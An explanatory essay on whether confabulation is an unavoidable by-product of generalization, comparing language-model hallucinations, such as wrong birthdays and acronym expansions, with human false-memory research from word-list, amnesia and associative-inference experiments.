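# Is confabulation an unavoidable cost of generalization in human memory and language models?

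## What is claimed, and what the words mean

A confabulation is a false statement that a person or a machine offers as memory or knowledge without intent to deceive. Psychologists can produce a small one in a few minutes by reading out a list of related words, such as sugar, candy, honey and bitter, and then asking people which words they heard. Many recall "sweet", which was not on the list. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* gives this effect, named after the psychologists Deese, Roediger and McDermott, as an example of memory error.

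Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also confabulate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which researchers asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

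An influential view traces both errors to generalization, which means using what known cases have in common to give correct answers about new ones. Someone who keeps the theme of a list rather than its exact words can use that theme later, but it can also lead them to falsely remember "sweet". A model that has learned how people write about birthdays can write a sensible sentence about anyone's birthday, even when it has no information about that person's. On this view, confabulation is a side effect of generalization that no amount of training will remove. The view could be right about human memory and wrong about language models, or the reverse, and whether it is right depends largely on what "unavoidable" means.

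The alternative to generalizing is to memorize. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, explained the difference in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. He said a system could just remember all the data it saw. A neural network, a program whose internal connections change strength as it learns, instead finds regularities and applies them to new data, so it can recognize a unicorn without ever having seen one.

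A person or model can also avoid error without knowing more by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A model that abstains on every question never confabulates, but it is useless. A count of false statements therefore means little without a count of the questions answered.

### The dispute over the word

A model's confabulations are usually called "hallucinations", which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements generated by language models. In people, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no basis in reality, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. A chatbot has no such experience when it invents a reference. Vannacci (2026) argues in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the medical journal *NEJM AI*, that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception and that "confabulation" is the better term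 to borrow. *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?* also says that these errors do not come from misperceiving the user's prompt, and adds that "hallucination" stigmatizes people who do hallucinate. In an exchange of letters that AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* covered for radiologists, Brender agreed that the word should be abandoned because of this stigma.

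Hinton prefers "confabulation" for a different reason. He said psychologists have studied confabulation in people since at least the 1930s, and he thinks chatbots do the same thing. Not everyone accepts the theory that this use of the word implies. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, criticise the metaphors of "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting". Doctors also use "confabulation" more narrowly, for the false recollections of some patients with brain damage, who believe what they say. Most people who apply the word to language models would rather not have to decide whether a model believes anything.

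Some language model researchers have narrowed the word in another direction. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" only for errors that a model makes however one changes the question or the way it generates its answer, presumably because the model lacks the knowledge or can't reach it. If the model gets a fact wrong in one phrasing and right in an equivalent one, the error is a "semantic illusion". *ReFACT* (2025) describes a looser usage, for fluent and plausible text that contains a subtle mistake, such as the statement that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration. The broad sense, any false statement offered as memory or knowledge without intent to deceive, is useful because it covers people and models without implying that they err for the same reason. "Hallucination" can then refer to confabulation by language models.

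### Pretraining, post-training and calibration

Pretraining fits a model to a large body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts the connection strengths to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Mathematically, it minimizes the average of −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to a text *x* from the training data. This quantity is log 2 for a text with probability 1/2 and log 1000 for a text with probability 1/1000, so training heavily penalizes a model for treating something that people do write as nearly impossible. The formula doesn't include whether a text is true, and OpenAI points out that the training text has no "true" or "false" labels, only examples of fluent language. The resulting model is called a base model.

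Post-training adjusts the base model's behaviour with examples, feedback or rewards. In the version Hinton described, paid workers ask the model questions and rate its answers, and further training makes the badly rated answers less likely. Hinton has a low opinion of the method, which he compared to writing a huge program full of bugs and then trying to fix them all. Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing the conspiracy theories and common misconceptions that models pick up from their training text, but the DeepSeek model that gave three wrong birthdays had also been through post-training.

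A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out true. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance, on about 20% of the days for which she forecast 20%, and so on. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Similarly, a model that assigns equal probability to each of the 365 possible birthdays of a stranger is calibrated, but if it names a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. The low probability of each date would justify abstaining, but calibration doesn't ensure that the model abstains.

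### Two kinds of error

Unlike the false birthdays, the false "sweet" is a pattern-based error. "Sweet" does belong with sugar and honey, and the person who recalls it has extended a real regularity to a case where it does not hold. *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* gives another example. People who read that a karate champion hit a cinder block very often infer that the block broke, which would usually happen but was not in the sentence. A plausible example for language models is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which Kalai and colleagues mention as one that may mislead certain models. Lead is heavier than feathers in nearly every other comparison, and a model that answers "lead" has applied that rule where it fails.

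A stranger's birthday is an arbitrary fact. Nobody can infer it from other facts, so a person or a model must store it or look it up. A false answer to a question about such a fact is an unsupported guess. OpenAI uses pet photographs to explain the difference between learnable patterns and arbitrary facts. Given millions of labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, the program would always make errors, however advanced it was, because nothing in a picture of a pet indicates its birthday.

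Real answers often mix the two. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy", while Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. The researchers had in mind the Production Guild of Great Britain. The first two answers have the right initials and sound like things that exist, so regularities clearly shaped them. But no regularity could have picked out the film-industry guild, and that makes them unsupported guesses. (DeepSeek's three birthdays were well-formed dates, too.)

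Some errors fit neither kind. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The number of Ds is not arbitrary, since anyone who can spell the word can count them. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, goes through the letters and answers correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor model, one that handles text in chunks rather than letters. More reasoning fixed the letter count and may well fix the error about the feathers and the lead, but it cannot produce a birthday that the model never stored.

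### The argument and its defenders

The case for unavoidable confabulation runs as follows.

1. In people, memory errors come from the processes that support inference.
2. Any learner with limited data or limited storage faces the same bind.
3. Language models err by the process with which they generalize.
4. So no training can remove the errors.

The best-known writers on the subject each hold only a part of this.

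The claim about people comes from Daniel Schacter, a psychologist at Harvard. In an interview for Wilde's *Extreme amnesia cases, AI, and our imagined futures* (2025), he said that certain memory errors may be a byproduct of a system that lets people recombine pieces of past experience to imagine new situations. People sometimes wrongly combine pieces from different events. Schacter was much more careful about machines. He told Wilde that chatbots make some errors that look like human ones, but he does not think anyone understands language models well enough to compare them with human memory in detail.

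Hinton readily compares confabulation in chatbots to human memory. In his account, events change the strengths of connections in the brain, and remembering means constructing something plausible from those strengths rather than retrieving a stored record. Some details will be right and others wrong, and people are not reliably more confident in the right ones. His evidence is John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified under oath during the Watergate scandal about meetings in the Oval Office, without knowing they had been taped. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later studied the testimony and found that Dean had put people in meetings they did not attend and attributed remarks to the wrong speakers, yet had conveyed the truth about the cover-up. Hinton said that chatbots also construct their answers from connection strengths, so confabulation makes them more like people. Dean is a good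 example of pattern-based error because he knew what those meetings were like and filled in the details to match. He is a weaker precedent for DeepSeek's wrong birthdays, which conveyed no broader truth.

Like Hinton, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, traces a model's true and false statements to a single process. In *Humans versus Machines*, he writes that the process by which language models generalize also creates their hallucinations, and would do so even with perfect data. But he blames the way these models generalize, not generalization itself. His 2001 book describes a different kind of generalization, and he expects better systems to treat facts as "first-class citizens" instead of relying on them to emerge from enough text. Marcus also rejects the comparison with people. Hinton had used him as an example of a person confabulating, saying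 that Marcus was making up how neural networks work. Marcus replied in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* with an example from ChatGPT, which had claimed that he owned a chicken named Henrietta, perhaps because an illustrator called Gary Oswalt had worked on a book titled *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He argued that healthy people rarely invent things so completely, and that the same error can in any case have many different causes. He is right about causes, so resemblance alone doesn't show that people and models confabulate for the same reason. Errors that look different may also share a cause.

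Kalai and his colleagues, most of whom were at OpenAI when they did the work, come closest to a proof, but what they prove supports only part of the argument. They write that pretraining unavoidably produces errors on facts that lack repeated support in the training data, but that recurring regularities such as grammar do not lead to errors of this kind. They still deny that hallucination is an inherent defect of language models, because a model can abstain. They hold that models keep guessing largely because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

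### Four meanings of "unavoidable"

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "unavoidable" for several claims. The weakest is that every model will give a false answer to some question, which could be true of a model that errs once in a billion answers. Even this claim needs a condition. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know". A proof that every system must err has to exclude such systems, for instance by requiring an answer to every question.

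A far more serious claim is that errors have a fixed minimum rate, meaning they cannot fall below a certain share of answers, however skilled the developers are. The result on one-off facts supports a claim of this type, but it applies to calibrated base models, and people mostly use models that have been through post-training.

Someone might mean instead that developers can remove the error only by giving up something else, such as breadth, the share of all valid outputs that a model can produce. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. How much this matters depends on how much is lost. The calculator with a database lacks nearly everything that makes a language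 model useful. A model that abstained only on the birthdays of strangers would give up almost nothing, because nearly all its guesses there were wrong.

Finally, "unavoidable" may mean that the same process produces both correct inferences and errors. Schacter suggests this about human memory, and Marcus asserts it about language models. This is a claim about causes and sets no minimum error rate, because a later check may catch the error. For example, someone about to report "sweet" can stop and ask whether she actually heard it. To show that no training can remove the errors, one would have to show that no later step, in a person or in a model, can catch them.

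## False memories built from gist

Hinton's view that people construct their memories goes back to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. For his book *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett had people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story, and write it out from memory at increasing intervals. According to *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, many of them unknowingly turned it into a more logical story with elements from their own culture. Canoes became boats, for example, and seal hunting became fishing. Bartlett concluded that people take in and recall each experience using organized knowledge from similar ones, which he called a "schema". De Brigard, Brady and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the emergence of memories*, note that the idea later returned under other names, including "script", "frame" and "gist", the general meaning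 someone keeps from an experience.

People who retell a strange story may tidy it up on purpose, so Bartlett's results leave some doubt about what his readers misremembered. In 1971 the psychologists John Bransford and Jeffery Franks tested recognition instead. They split a scene into four simple ideas: the ants were in the kitchen, the ants ate the jelly, the jelly was sweet, and the jelly was on the table. People heard sentences that contained one, two or three of these ideas, mixed with sentences about other scenes, but never a sentence with all four. Afterwards they were most confident that they had heard the full version, "The ants in the kitchen ate the sweet jelly which was on the table". They confidently rejected sentences that mixed ideas from different scenes. Apparently they had combined the ideas into one scene and remembered the scene rather than the wording. The full sentence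 describes the scene correctly, so their only mistake was to think they had heard it.

### The word-list task

The word lists that make people recall "sweet" have a precedent from 1894. According to *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception*, Edwin Kirkpatrick read students lists that included "thimble" and "knife", and many of them also recalled "needle" and "fork", which were not on the lists. James Deese studied the effect systematically in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived his method in 1995.

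In their version, the experimenter chooses a common word, such as "sleep", and reads out words strongly associated with it, starting with the strongest: bed, rest, awake, tired, dream and so on. The experimenter never reads "sleep" itself. People then recall as many words as they can, in any order. After several lists, they take a recognition test that mixes words they heard, the unread common words and unrelated words. For each word they call "old", they also say whether they remember the moment of hearing it or just know it was on the list.

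In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, which used twelve-word lists, students recalled 65% of the words they had heard and 40% of the missing words, about the same rate as for words from the middle of a list. False recall rose to 55% in the second experiment, which used fifteen-word lists. Schacter, Verfaellie and Pradere (1996), in *The Neuropsychology of Memory Illusions*, report that students in one of these experiments recognized 79% of the words they had heard and 81% of the missing words if they had first tried to recall the list. If they had done an unrelated task instead, the figures were 65% and 72%. The students were as confident about the missing words as about the real ones, and they claimed to remember hearing them just as often.

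*How gist and association affect false memory* describes the effect as robust across many populations and variations of the task. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* notes that people make the error even when experimenters tell them to avoid it. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the list. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists built to produce the error and found that some worked much better than others, so a clear theme is evidently not enough to make everyone produce the missing word.

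### Two accounts of the error

One explanation is fuzzy-trace theory, which Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed. On this theory, people store two traces of an experience in parallel. A verbatim trace holds exact details, such as the word "bed" in the experimenter's voice. A gist trace holds the meaning, in this case that the words were about sleep. When someone later sees "bed" on a recognition test, either trace can support the correct answer. "Sleep" has no verbatim trace, since nobody said it, but it fits the gist very well. If the verbatim traces are out of reach, the person relies on gist and says "old". Schacter and colleagues raised a difficulty for this account, which is that it treated gist as a source of vague familiarity, while people often report vivid memories of the missing word. (Brainerd and Reyna later extended the theory to cover such cases.)

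The activation account explains false memories by links between words rather than by the meaning of the whole list. Hearing "bed" activates related words in memory, including "sleep". "Rest", "tired" and "dream" activate it again, until "sleep" is as available as a word the person heard. At the test, "sleep" comes to mind easily, and the person has to work out why. This is source monitoring, or judging where a remembered detail came from, including whether one experienced or inferred it. Someone who mistakes her own thought of the word for something the experimenter said will report "sleep". In one version, people consciously think of the missing word while they listen, and in another the activation is unconscious. The conscious version explains the vivid memories more easily, because the person did experience the word, by thinking of it.

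Both accounts also explain how people can avoid the error. In fuzzy-trace theory, they can check their verbatim traces, and in the activation account, they can correctly judge whether the word was on the list or only came to mind. So neither account implies that everyone who grasps the theme of a list must falsely remember the missing word.

### Patients who make fewer of these errors

If the same information supports both true and false memories, people who lose it should have fewer of both. Schacter and colleagues tested this with twelve patients with severe amnesia and twelve people with intact memory, matched for age, education and intelligence. Half of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that can follow long-term alcoholism. The others had brain damage from causes such as encephalitis or a lack of oxygen. Everyone heard sixteen of Roediger and McDermott's fifteen-word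 lists. They took a recall test after half of the lists and did arithmetic after the other half, then took a recognition test at the end.

| Share of words called "old" | Amnesic patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Words they heard | 50% | 84% |
| Ordinary words from lists they did not hear | 34% | 18% |
| Missing words from lists they heard | 59% | 86% |
| Missing words from lists they did not hear | 43% | 29% |

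The patients falsely recognized far fewer of the missing words. They also said "old" more often to words unrelated to the lists, so the raw figures understate the difference. Schacter and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the rate for unheard lists from the rate for heard ones. After the correction, true recognition was 16% for the patients and 66% for the controls, and false recognition was 16% and 57%, so the patients had lost most of their memory for the lists along with most of the error.

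Amnesic patients also falsely recognized unrelated words more often than healthy people did. Schacter and colleagues suggest that healthy people use the theme of the lists to reject unrelated words, while patients with a weak grasp of the theme have to guess. If so, gist causes errors that fit the theme but also helps prevent unsupported guesses. In a 1973 study they discuss, amnesic patients were more likely than controls to falsely recognize a word such as "chair" after seeing "table". A single related word probably provided too little of a theme to mislead anyone, and healthy people could reject "chair" because they remembered "table". Schacter and colleagues predicted that as the number of related words grew, amnesic patients would go from making more of these errors than healthy people to making fewer.

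The results also count against an activation account that explains false memories by source confusion alone. Amnesic patients are worse than healthy people at remembering sources. If they had thought of the missing word, "sleep", as often as healthy people did while listening, and had remembered that thought equally well, they should have made more errors. Schacter and colleagues infer that the patients thought of the word less often, failed to link it to the rest of the list, or forgot it.

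The evidence from recall is much weaker. The patients recalled 27% of the words they had heard, against 52% for the controls, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missing words they falsely recalled (29% against 33%). Missing words did make up a smaller share of the patients' wrong answers, partly because the patients gave more wrong answers of other kinds, many of them words from earlier lists. Melo, Winocur and Moscovitch (1999), in *False Recall and False Recognition*, found more false recall than normal in patients whose amnesia came from damage deep in the brain, outside the frontal lobes, although these patients had less false recognition. Melo and colleagues proposed that false memories become unusually common when someone remembers part of a list, can extract its gist and is bad at checking what comes to mind. An amnesic patient tested immediately after a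 list may still remember enough of the gist to produce "sleep" but too little detail to reject it.

A second group of patients has damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Warren, Jones and Duff (2014), in *False recall is reduced by damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, gave the word-list task to seven such patients and fourteen healthy people. The patients falsely recalled significantly fewer of the missing words, but their false recognition was only marginally lower. Warren and colleagues think that this region increases the influence of general knowledge on what people remember. Melo and colleagues, however, had found that patients with frontal damage but no amnesia had more false recall than normal. The results may differ because the two groups had damage in different parts of the frontal lobes.

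Spalding, Schlichting and colleagues (2018), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Necessary for Normal Associative Inference and Memory Integration*, studied a useful side of the process, associative inference, which means linking A to C because each was seen with B at a different time. Someone who sees a woman with a baby, and later sees a man with the same baby, may infer that the two adults are a couple. Five patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage and ten healthy people studied pairs of pictured objects, A with B and later B with C. The experimenters then explained how the pairs overlapped and asked which of three objects was indirectly linked to A. By the second round of tests on the studied pairs, both groups scored at least 95%. The patients averaged 48% on the inferences and the healthy people 76%, where guessing would give 33% (*p* = 0.028). The gap was almost the same when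 Spalding and colleagues counted only inferences for which the person had remembered both pairs.

The two results suggest that the same damage impairs inference and reduces false recall, as expected if both depend on the same process. But the samples are very small. One of the five patients got 78% of the inferences right, slightly above the healthy average, while the other four ranged from 31% to 51%. The studies also measured inference and false recall separately, so we can't tell whether the patients who infer worst have the fewest false recalls. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. People recall items better right after seeing them in a familiar layout, such as a telephone keypad. In Race, Tobin and Verfaellie (2023), nine patients with damage to this region benefited from the layout as much as healthy people did, and two benefited less.

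Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does not make memory more accurate overall. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that patients with this damage make fewer errors on word lists, yet it is also the damage researchers most often link to clinical confabulation. Some confabulating patients set off by train for a job they held when young. So a patient can lose the tendency to falsely recall "sleep" and still have far more serious false memories.

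### The adaptive argument

Findings like these bear on Schacter's suggestion that some memory errors are a by-product of the ability to recombine past experiences. Schacter and others argue that memory is useful mainly because it helps people plan and predict what will happen. When people combine information from several events to do this, they can lose track of what they experienced and what they inferred. *How to optimize knowledge construction in the brain* similarly describes false memories as an undesirable consequence of the brain's predictive processes.

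De Brigard and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that useful learning can cause false memories, because they gave people the relevant knowledge in the laboratory. A hundred people learned to identify "avlonias", an invented species of flower, by a feature such as a yellow centre. They then studied twenty new flowers and took a recognition test. The comparison flowers had another feature, such as six petals, that had appeared just as often during training but that participants had not been taught to look for. People correctly recognized 71% of the avlonias they had studied and 67% of the comparison flowers. They also falsely recognized 54% of new avlonias and 44% of new comparison flowers. The differences disappeared when people had not learned the category. Learning may have changed what people remembered, or just made them readier to say "old" to any avlonia. Either way, it increased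 false recognition more than correct recognition. It also allowed people to identify avlonias they had never seen.

This supports the claim that one process has both good and bad effects, but it doesn't show that the process could not work without the bad ones. A smoke alarm sensitive enough to detect every fire may also go off when someone burns toast, but a second sensor could prevent those false alarms without missing any fires. The results from the patients suggest that gist is a cause of the error, since without gist there is little false recognition of the missing words. They can't show that nobody can have gist without the error, because testing that requires people whose grasp of gist is intact.

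The healthy people in Schacter and colleagues' study falsely recalled the missing word for only a third of the lists. They recalled an average of 7.6 correct words from those lists and 8.0 from the others, so they could recall a list well without making the error. But on the later recognition test, they said "old" to 76% of the missing words that they had not recalled. They had evidently remembered the theme, and whether it led to a false memory depended partly on how the experimenters tested their memory.

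Fuzzy-trace theory also allows for gist memory without error, because it holds that people store details alongside the gist and recall falsely when they can't retrieve the details. Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, a study of 202 people in which poor memory for details predicted false recall but skill at generalizing did not.

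## Inference across separate events, and its effect on memory for each

The word-list experiments measure a memory error but no useful inference. Someone who falsely recalls "sweet" has grasped the list's theme, but the experimenter never asks her to use it. Schacter's suggestion implies, more specifically, that when people combine two events to work out something true, they should become more likely to mix up the details of those events.

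Schacter and Addis set out this idea in 2007 as the "constructive episodic simulation hypothesis". Carpenter and Schacter (2017) wrote in *Flexible Retrieval* that they knew of no study that had directly tested whether one process produces both the inference and the errors. They used an associative inference task like the one Spalding and colleagues gave to patients, but added backgrounds to the pictures so that participants would have details to mix up.

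### The white couch and the brown couch

In the first session, participants look at 72 scenes for ten seconds each. One scene shows a man (A) with a toy truck (B) in a room with a white couch. In a later scene, a boy (C) has the same truck in a room with a brown couch. The man and the boy never appear together, but someone who remembers both scenes can link them through the truck. The scenes include 24 such sets of three, along with 24 scenes whose people and objects appear only once. Participants' task is to learn who goes with which object, which people share an object, and what is in the background.

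A day or two later, the inference test shows the man and asks which of two other people is linked to him. The wrong choice is someone from another scene, so recognizing a face doesn't help. Other questions test memory for the backgrounds. One shows the man and asks whether his couch was white, brown or grey, and then whether the participant remembers seeing that colour in the first set of images, the second set or both, or is "unsure". Carpenter and Schacter counted a false memory when someone chose brown and placed the brown couch in the man's scene or in both scenes. They counted grey answers separately, because neither scene had a grey couch. If people had simply become careless or forgetful, they would have chosen grey more often too.

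People answered the background questions for half of the sets before the inference test and for the other half afterwards. The order matters because people could link the man to the boy at two different times. When the boy appears with the truck, they may immediately think of the man and store all three together, which psychologists call "integrative encoding". Or they may store two separate scenes and combine them only during the test. If storing them together causes the confusion, people should mix up the couches more often in sets that they can link, even before the inference test. If combining them during the test causes it, the extra errors should appear only afterwards.

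Carpenter and Schacter analysed only the sets for which people remembered both the man with the truck and the boy with the truck. This made it less likely that people failed an inference simply because they had forgotten a scene. Each experiment had 24 people in the final analysis.

| False memories, as a share of background questions | Successful inference: asked before → after | Failed inference: asked before → after |
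|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (one-day delay) | 21% → 27% | 22% → 21% |
| Experiment 2 (two-day delay, "neither" allowed as an answer) | 22% → 28% | 25% → 22% |
| Experiment 3 (30-minute break before the later questions) | 22% → 27% | 23% → 21% |
| Experiment 4 (only inferences tested before the later questions) | 19% → 26% | 23% → 23% |

False memories rose after successful inferences in all four experiments, and never rose significantly after failed ones. Before the inference test, people confused the couches about equally often whether or not they later made the inference. So the errors seem to come from combining the scenes at the test rather than from storing them together. Carpenter and Schacter caution that people saw each scene only once, and that repeated viewing might lead them to store the scenes together and so make similar errors.

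Experiment 2 allowed people to answer "neither" on the inference test, which reduced the number of lucky guesses that counted as successful inferences. In Experiment 3, people did half an hour of unrelated tasks, such as simple sums, before the second set of background questions, and the effect remained. In these first three experiments, people had also answered questions about the direct pairs, such as the man and the truck, before the later background questions. Recalling those pairs, rather than linking the man to the boy, could have caused the errors. In Experiment 4, Carpenter and Schacter moved the questions about direct pairs to the end, and false memories still rose after successful inferences.

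Another possible explanation is that making an inference leaves people more willing to commit to an answer, right or wrong. In Experiment 1, correct memories also rose after successful inferences, from 17% to 23%, mainly because people answered "unsure" less often when asked where they had seen a detail. But if people were simply more willing to answer, they should also have reported more grey couches, and they didn't. In the other three experiments, correct memories did not change significantly while false ones increased.

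The effect is small, since a rise of six percentage points means about one extra false memory for every seventeen questions. People already had false memories on about a fifth of the questions before they made any inference, so most of their errors had some other cause. The figures for failed inferences are also imprecise because there were few failures. In Experiment 1, people got 80% of the inferences right, which left an average of only two or three failures among the twelve sets in each half. The same pattern appeared in four experiments, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but all four came from one laboratory and used nearly the same materials.

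### What the error is, and when it happens

Carpenter and Schacter think linking the man to the boy requires people to recall both scenes, including the couches. When people combine the man and the boy into a new memory, they may combine the backgrounds as well. Earlier work had shown that recalling a memory can leave it open to change, especially if the person encounters something new at the same time.

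Recalling both scenes might be enough to cause the errors, even without any inference. Carpenter and Schacter argue against this because people also remembered both direct pairs in the sets where the inference failed, so they should have recalled both scenes there too. This argument is weaker than the rest, because someone may remember the boy's truck when asked about the boy but not think of him when trying to find a match for the man. Failed inferences may therefore include many cases in which only one scene came to mind.

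The brown couch is a different sort of error from "sweet". The person really did see a brown couch, but she has attached it to the wrong event, which is a failure of source monitoring. She has not extended a regularity too far, because nothing about men, boys or toy trucks suggests a brown couch. Carpenter and Schacter chose this sort of task because earlier studies of inference and memory had mostly used sentences and stories whose gaps people could fill from general knowledge.

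The two errors also differ in timing. In fuzzy-trace theory, people already can't access the details when they falsely recognize "sleep". In this experiment, people who successfully inferred the link between the man and the boy had been no worse at telling the couches apart beforehand. The confusion between the two scenes came afterwards. This supports the claim that inference can cause memory errors, but it also means the inference did not depend on them.

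### Inference without the extra errors

In *Flexible Retrieval Mechanisms Supporting Successful Inference Produce False Memories*, Carpenter and Schacter (2018) found that false memories rose from 25% to 31% after successful inferences in a new group of 24 young adults. They found no effect in 24 people aged 65 to 85, although one might expect a larger effect in older adults because they often confuse the sources of their memories.

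The older people also made fewer correct inferences than this young group (61% against 71%), which complicates the comparison. Carpenter and Schacter therefore compared the older people with the young adults from Experiment 2 of the earlier study, who had waited two days instead of one. Those young adults got 64% of the inferences right, and both groups had false memories on 29% of all background questions. Again, only the young adults had more false memories after successful inferences than after failed ones.

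So people can make these inferences without the added confusion. Better memory doesn't explain how the older adults did so, since their overall error rate was higher than that of the young adults who had waited one day. Carpenter and Schacter suggest that older people recall the couches and other background details less fully when they link the man to the boy, and so have less to mix up. The amnesic patients who heard the word lists are a more extreme example. Carpenter and Schacter call their account tentative because it rests on a single experiment. A sample of 24 could also miss an effect as small as the one in the young adults.

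A brain-imaging study gives some support to their account of the young adults' errors. In *Reinstatement of item-specific contextual details during retrieval supports recombination-related false memories*, Carpenter, Thakral and colleagues (2021) looked at patterns of brain activity while people tried to remember a scene's details. After a successful inference, the patterns resembled those for the wrong, overlapping scene more closely than after a failed one. This happened in several regions, including the front of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for remembering events. The more active the hippocampus was during the inference, the more strongly the pattern for the wrong scene reappeared in a part of the temporal lobe, and stronger reappearance went with more misplaced details. These correlations can't establish that the activity caused the errors, but they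 are what one would expect if people bring the brown couch to mind while linking the man to the boy, and later take it for part of the man's scene.

### When two things share one association

A related task tests "acquired equivalence", the tendency to treat two things as alike because they have something in common. *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm* (Bowman, de Araujo Sanchez and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two friends from New York, Kyle and Brad. If Kyle says he is spending the summer at the Jersey Shore, you may assume that Brad has similar plans, and you might later remember Brad telling you so, although he never did. This inference is less certain than the one about the man and the boy, because Brad may hate the beach. Experimenters therefore measure how often people make such inferences, but don't treat them as the only correct answer.

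In *Conceptual relatedness promotes memory generalization at the cost of detailed recollection* (Melega and Sheldon, 2023), people learned by trial and error that two objects went with the same outdoor scene, and that one of the objects also went with a second scene. The experiment tested whether they would choose the second scene for the other object too. In half of the pairs, both objects came from the same category, such as a pencil and a pair of scissors; in the rest, they were unrelated, such as a keyboard and a toothbrush. Afterwards people took a recognition test that included objects that looked similar to the ones they had studied.

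Melega and Sheldon ran the experiment three times, with 24, 41 and 33 people. Each time, people generalized more between related objects than between unrelated ones, and mistook more of the similar-looking objects for ones they had seen. In the second experiment, they chose the expected scene 85% of the time for related objects and 70% for unrelated ones. When the recognition test showed an object similar to the second one in a pair, they wrongly called it "old" 61% of the time if the pair was related and 42% if it was not. How often people recognized the objects they had studied did not differ between related and unrelated objects.

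These results show that relatedness increases both generalization and error, but one need not cause the other. Office supplies may be easier to confuse in memory even if no one has drawn an inference about them. People could also have guessed that two office supplies belong with the same scene, without combining any memories. Melega and Sheldon did not check whether people made more errors about the particular objects they had generalized over, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Carpenter and Schacter's results are stronger on this point because they compared sets where a person made the inference with sets where the same person did not.

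Bowman and colleagues instead varied how alike two faces looked. People learned where each man lived and where one of them went on holiday, then chose a holiday for the other man. Choosing the same one counted as generalizing. Each face was a computer blend of two photographs. Similar faces shared one photograph, which made up half of each face, and dissimilar faces shared none. The 40 people in the first experiment generalized 73% of the time between similar faces and 44% of the time between dissimilar ones, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They then had to say when they had seen each combination of a face and scenes. For 58% of the similar pairs and 40% of the dissimilar ones, they wrongly said they had seen the untrained combination during training as well as on the test.

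Similarity again increased both generalization and false memories. But people had false memories for 40% of the dissimilar pairs even though they did not generalize between those faces, which means many of these errors had nothing to do with generalization. One likely reason is that everyone had just seen each untrained combination six times on the test and could easily misremember it as part of the training.

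In a second experiment, with 37 people, Bowman and colleagues varied the share of each face that came from the common photograph.

| Share of the common photograph in each face | Generalized to the other face | False memory of having studied the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 42% |
| 25% | 52% | 39% |
| 50% | 73% | 53% |
| 75% | 80% | 76% |

The results at the highest level of similarity are weaker evidence than they appear that inference and false memory go together, because people couldn't tell such similar faces apart. In a third experiment, they called new faces "old" over 90% of the time if the faces were that similar to ones they had studied. Someone who thinks Kyle and Brad are the same man will give Brad the same holiday as Kyle and remember learning about it, without inferring anything.

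At the 50% level, people could tell the faces apart, and generalization was significantly higher than at the 1% level, while false memory was not. This is only weak evidence that generalization can increase without more false memory, because false memory still rose from 42% to 53%, and a direct test found no significant difference between the effects of similarity on the two measures. Bowman and colleagues conclude from the whole series that similarity can promote generalization with or without a loss of accuracy.

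The idea that people store related associations together during training comes largely from an influential 2008 study by Shohamy and Wagner. *Retrieval-based inference in the acquired equivalence paradigm* explains that people in that study who generalized well answered the untrained questions almost as fast as the trained ones, as if they had already stored the answers. If they had, they might well mistake those answers for ones they had learned in training. Shohamy and Wagner did report signs of this confusion, but only from informal conversations after the experiment.

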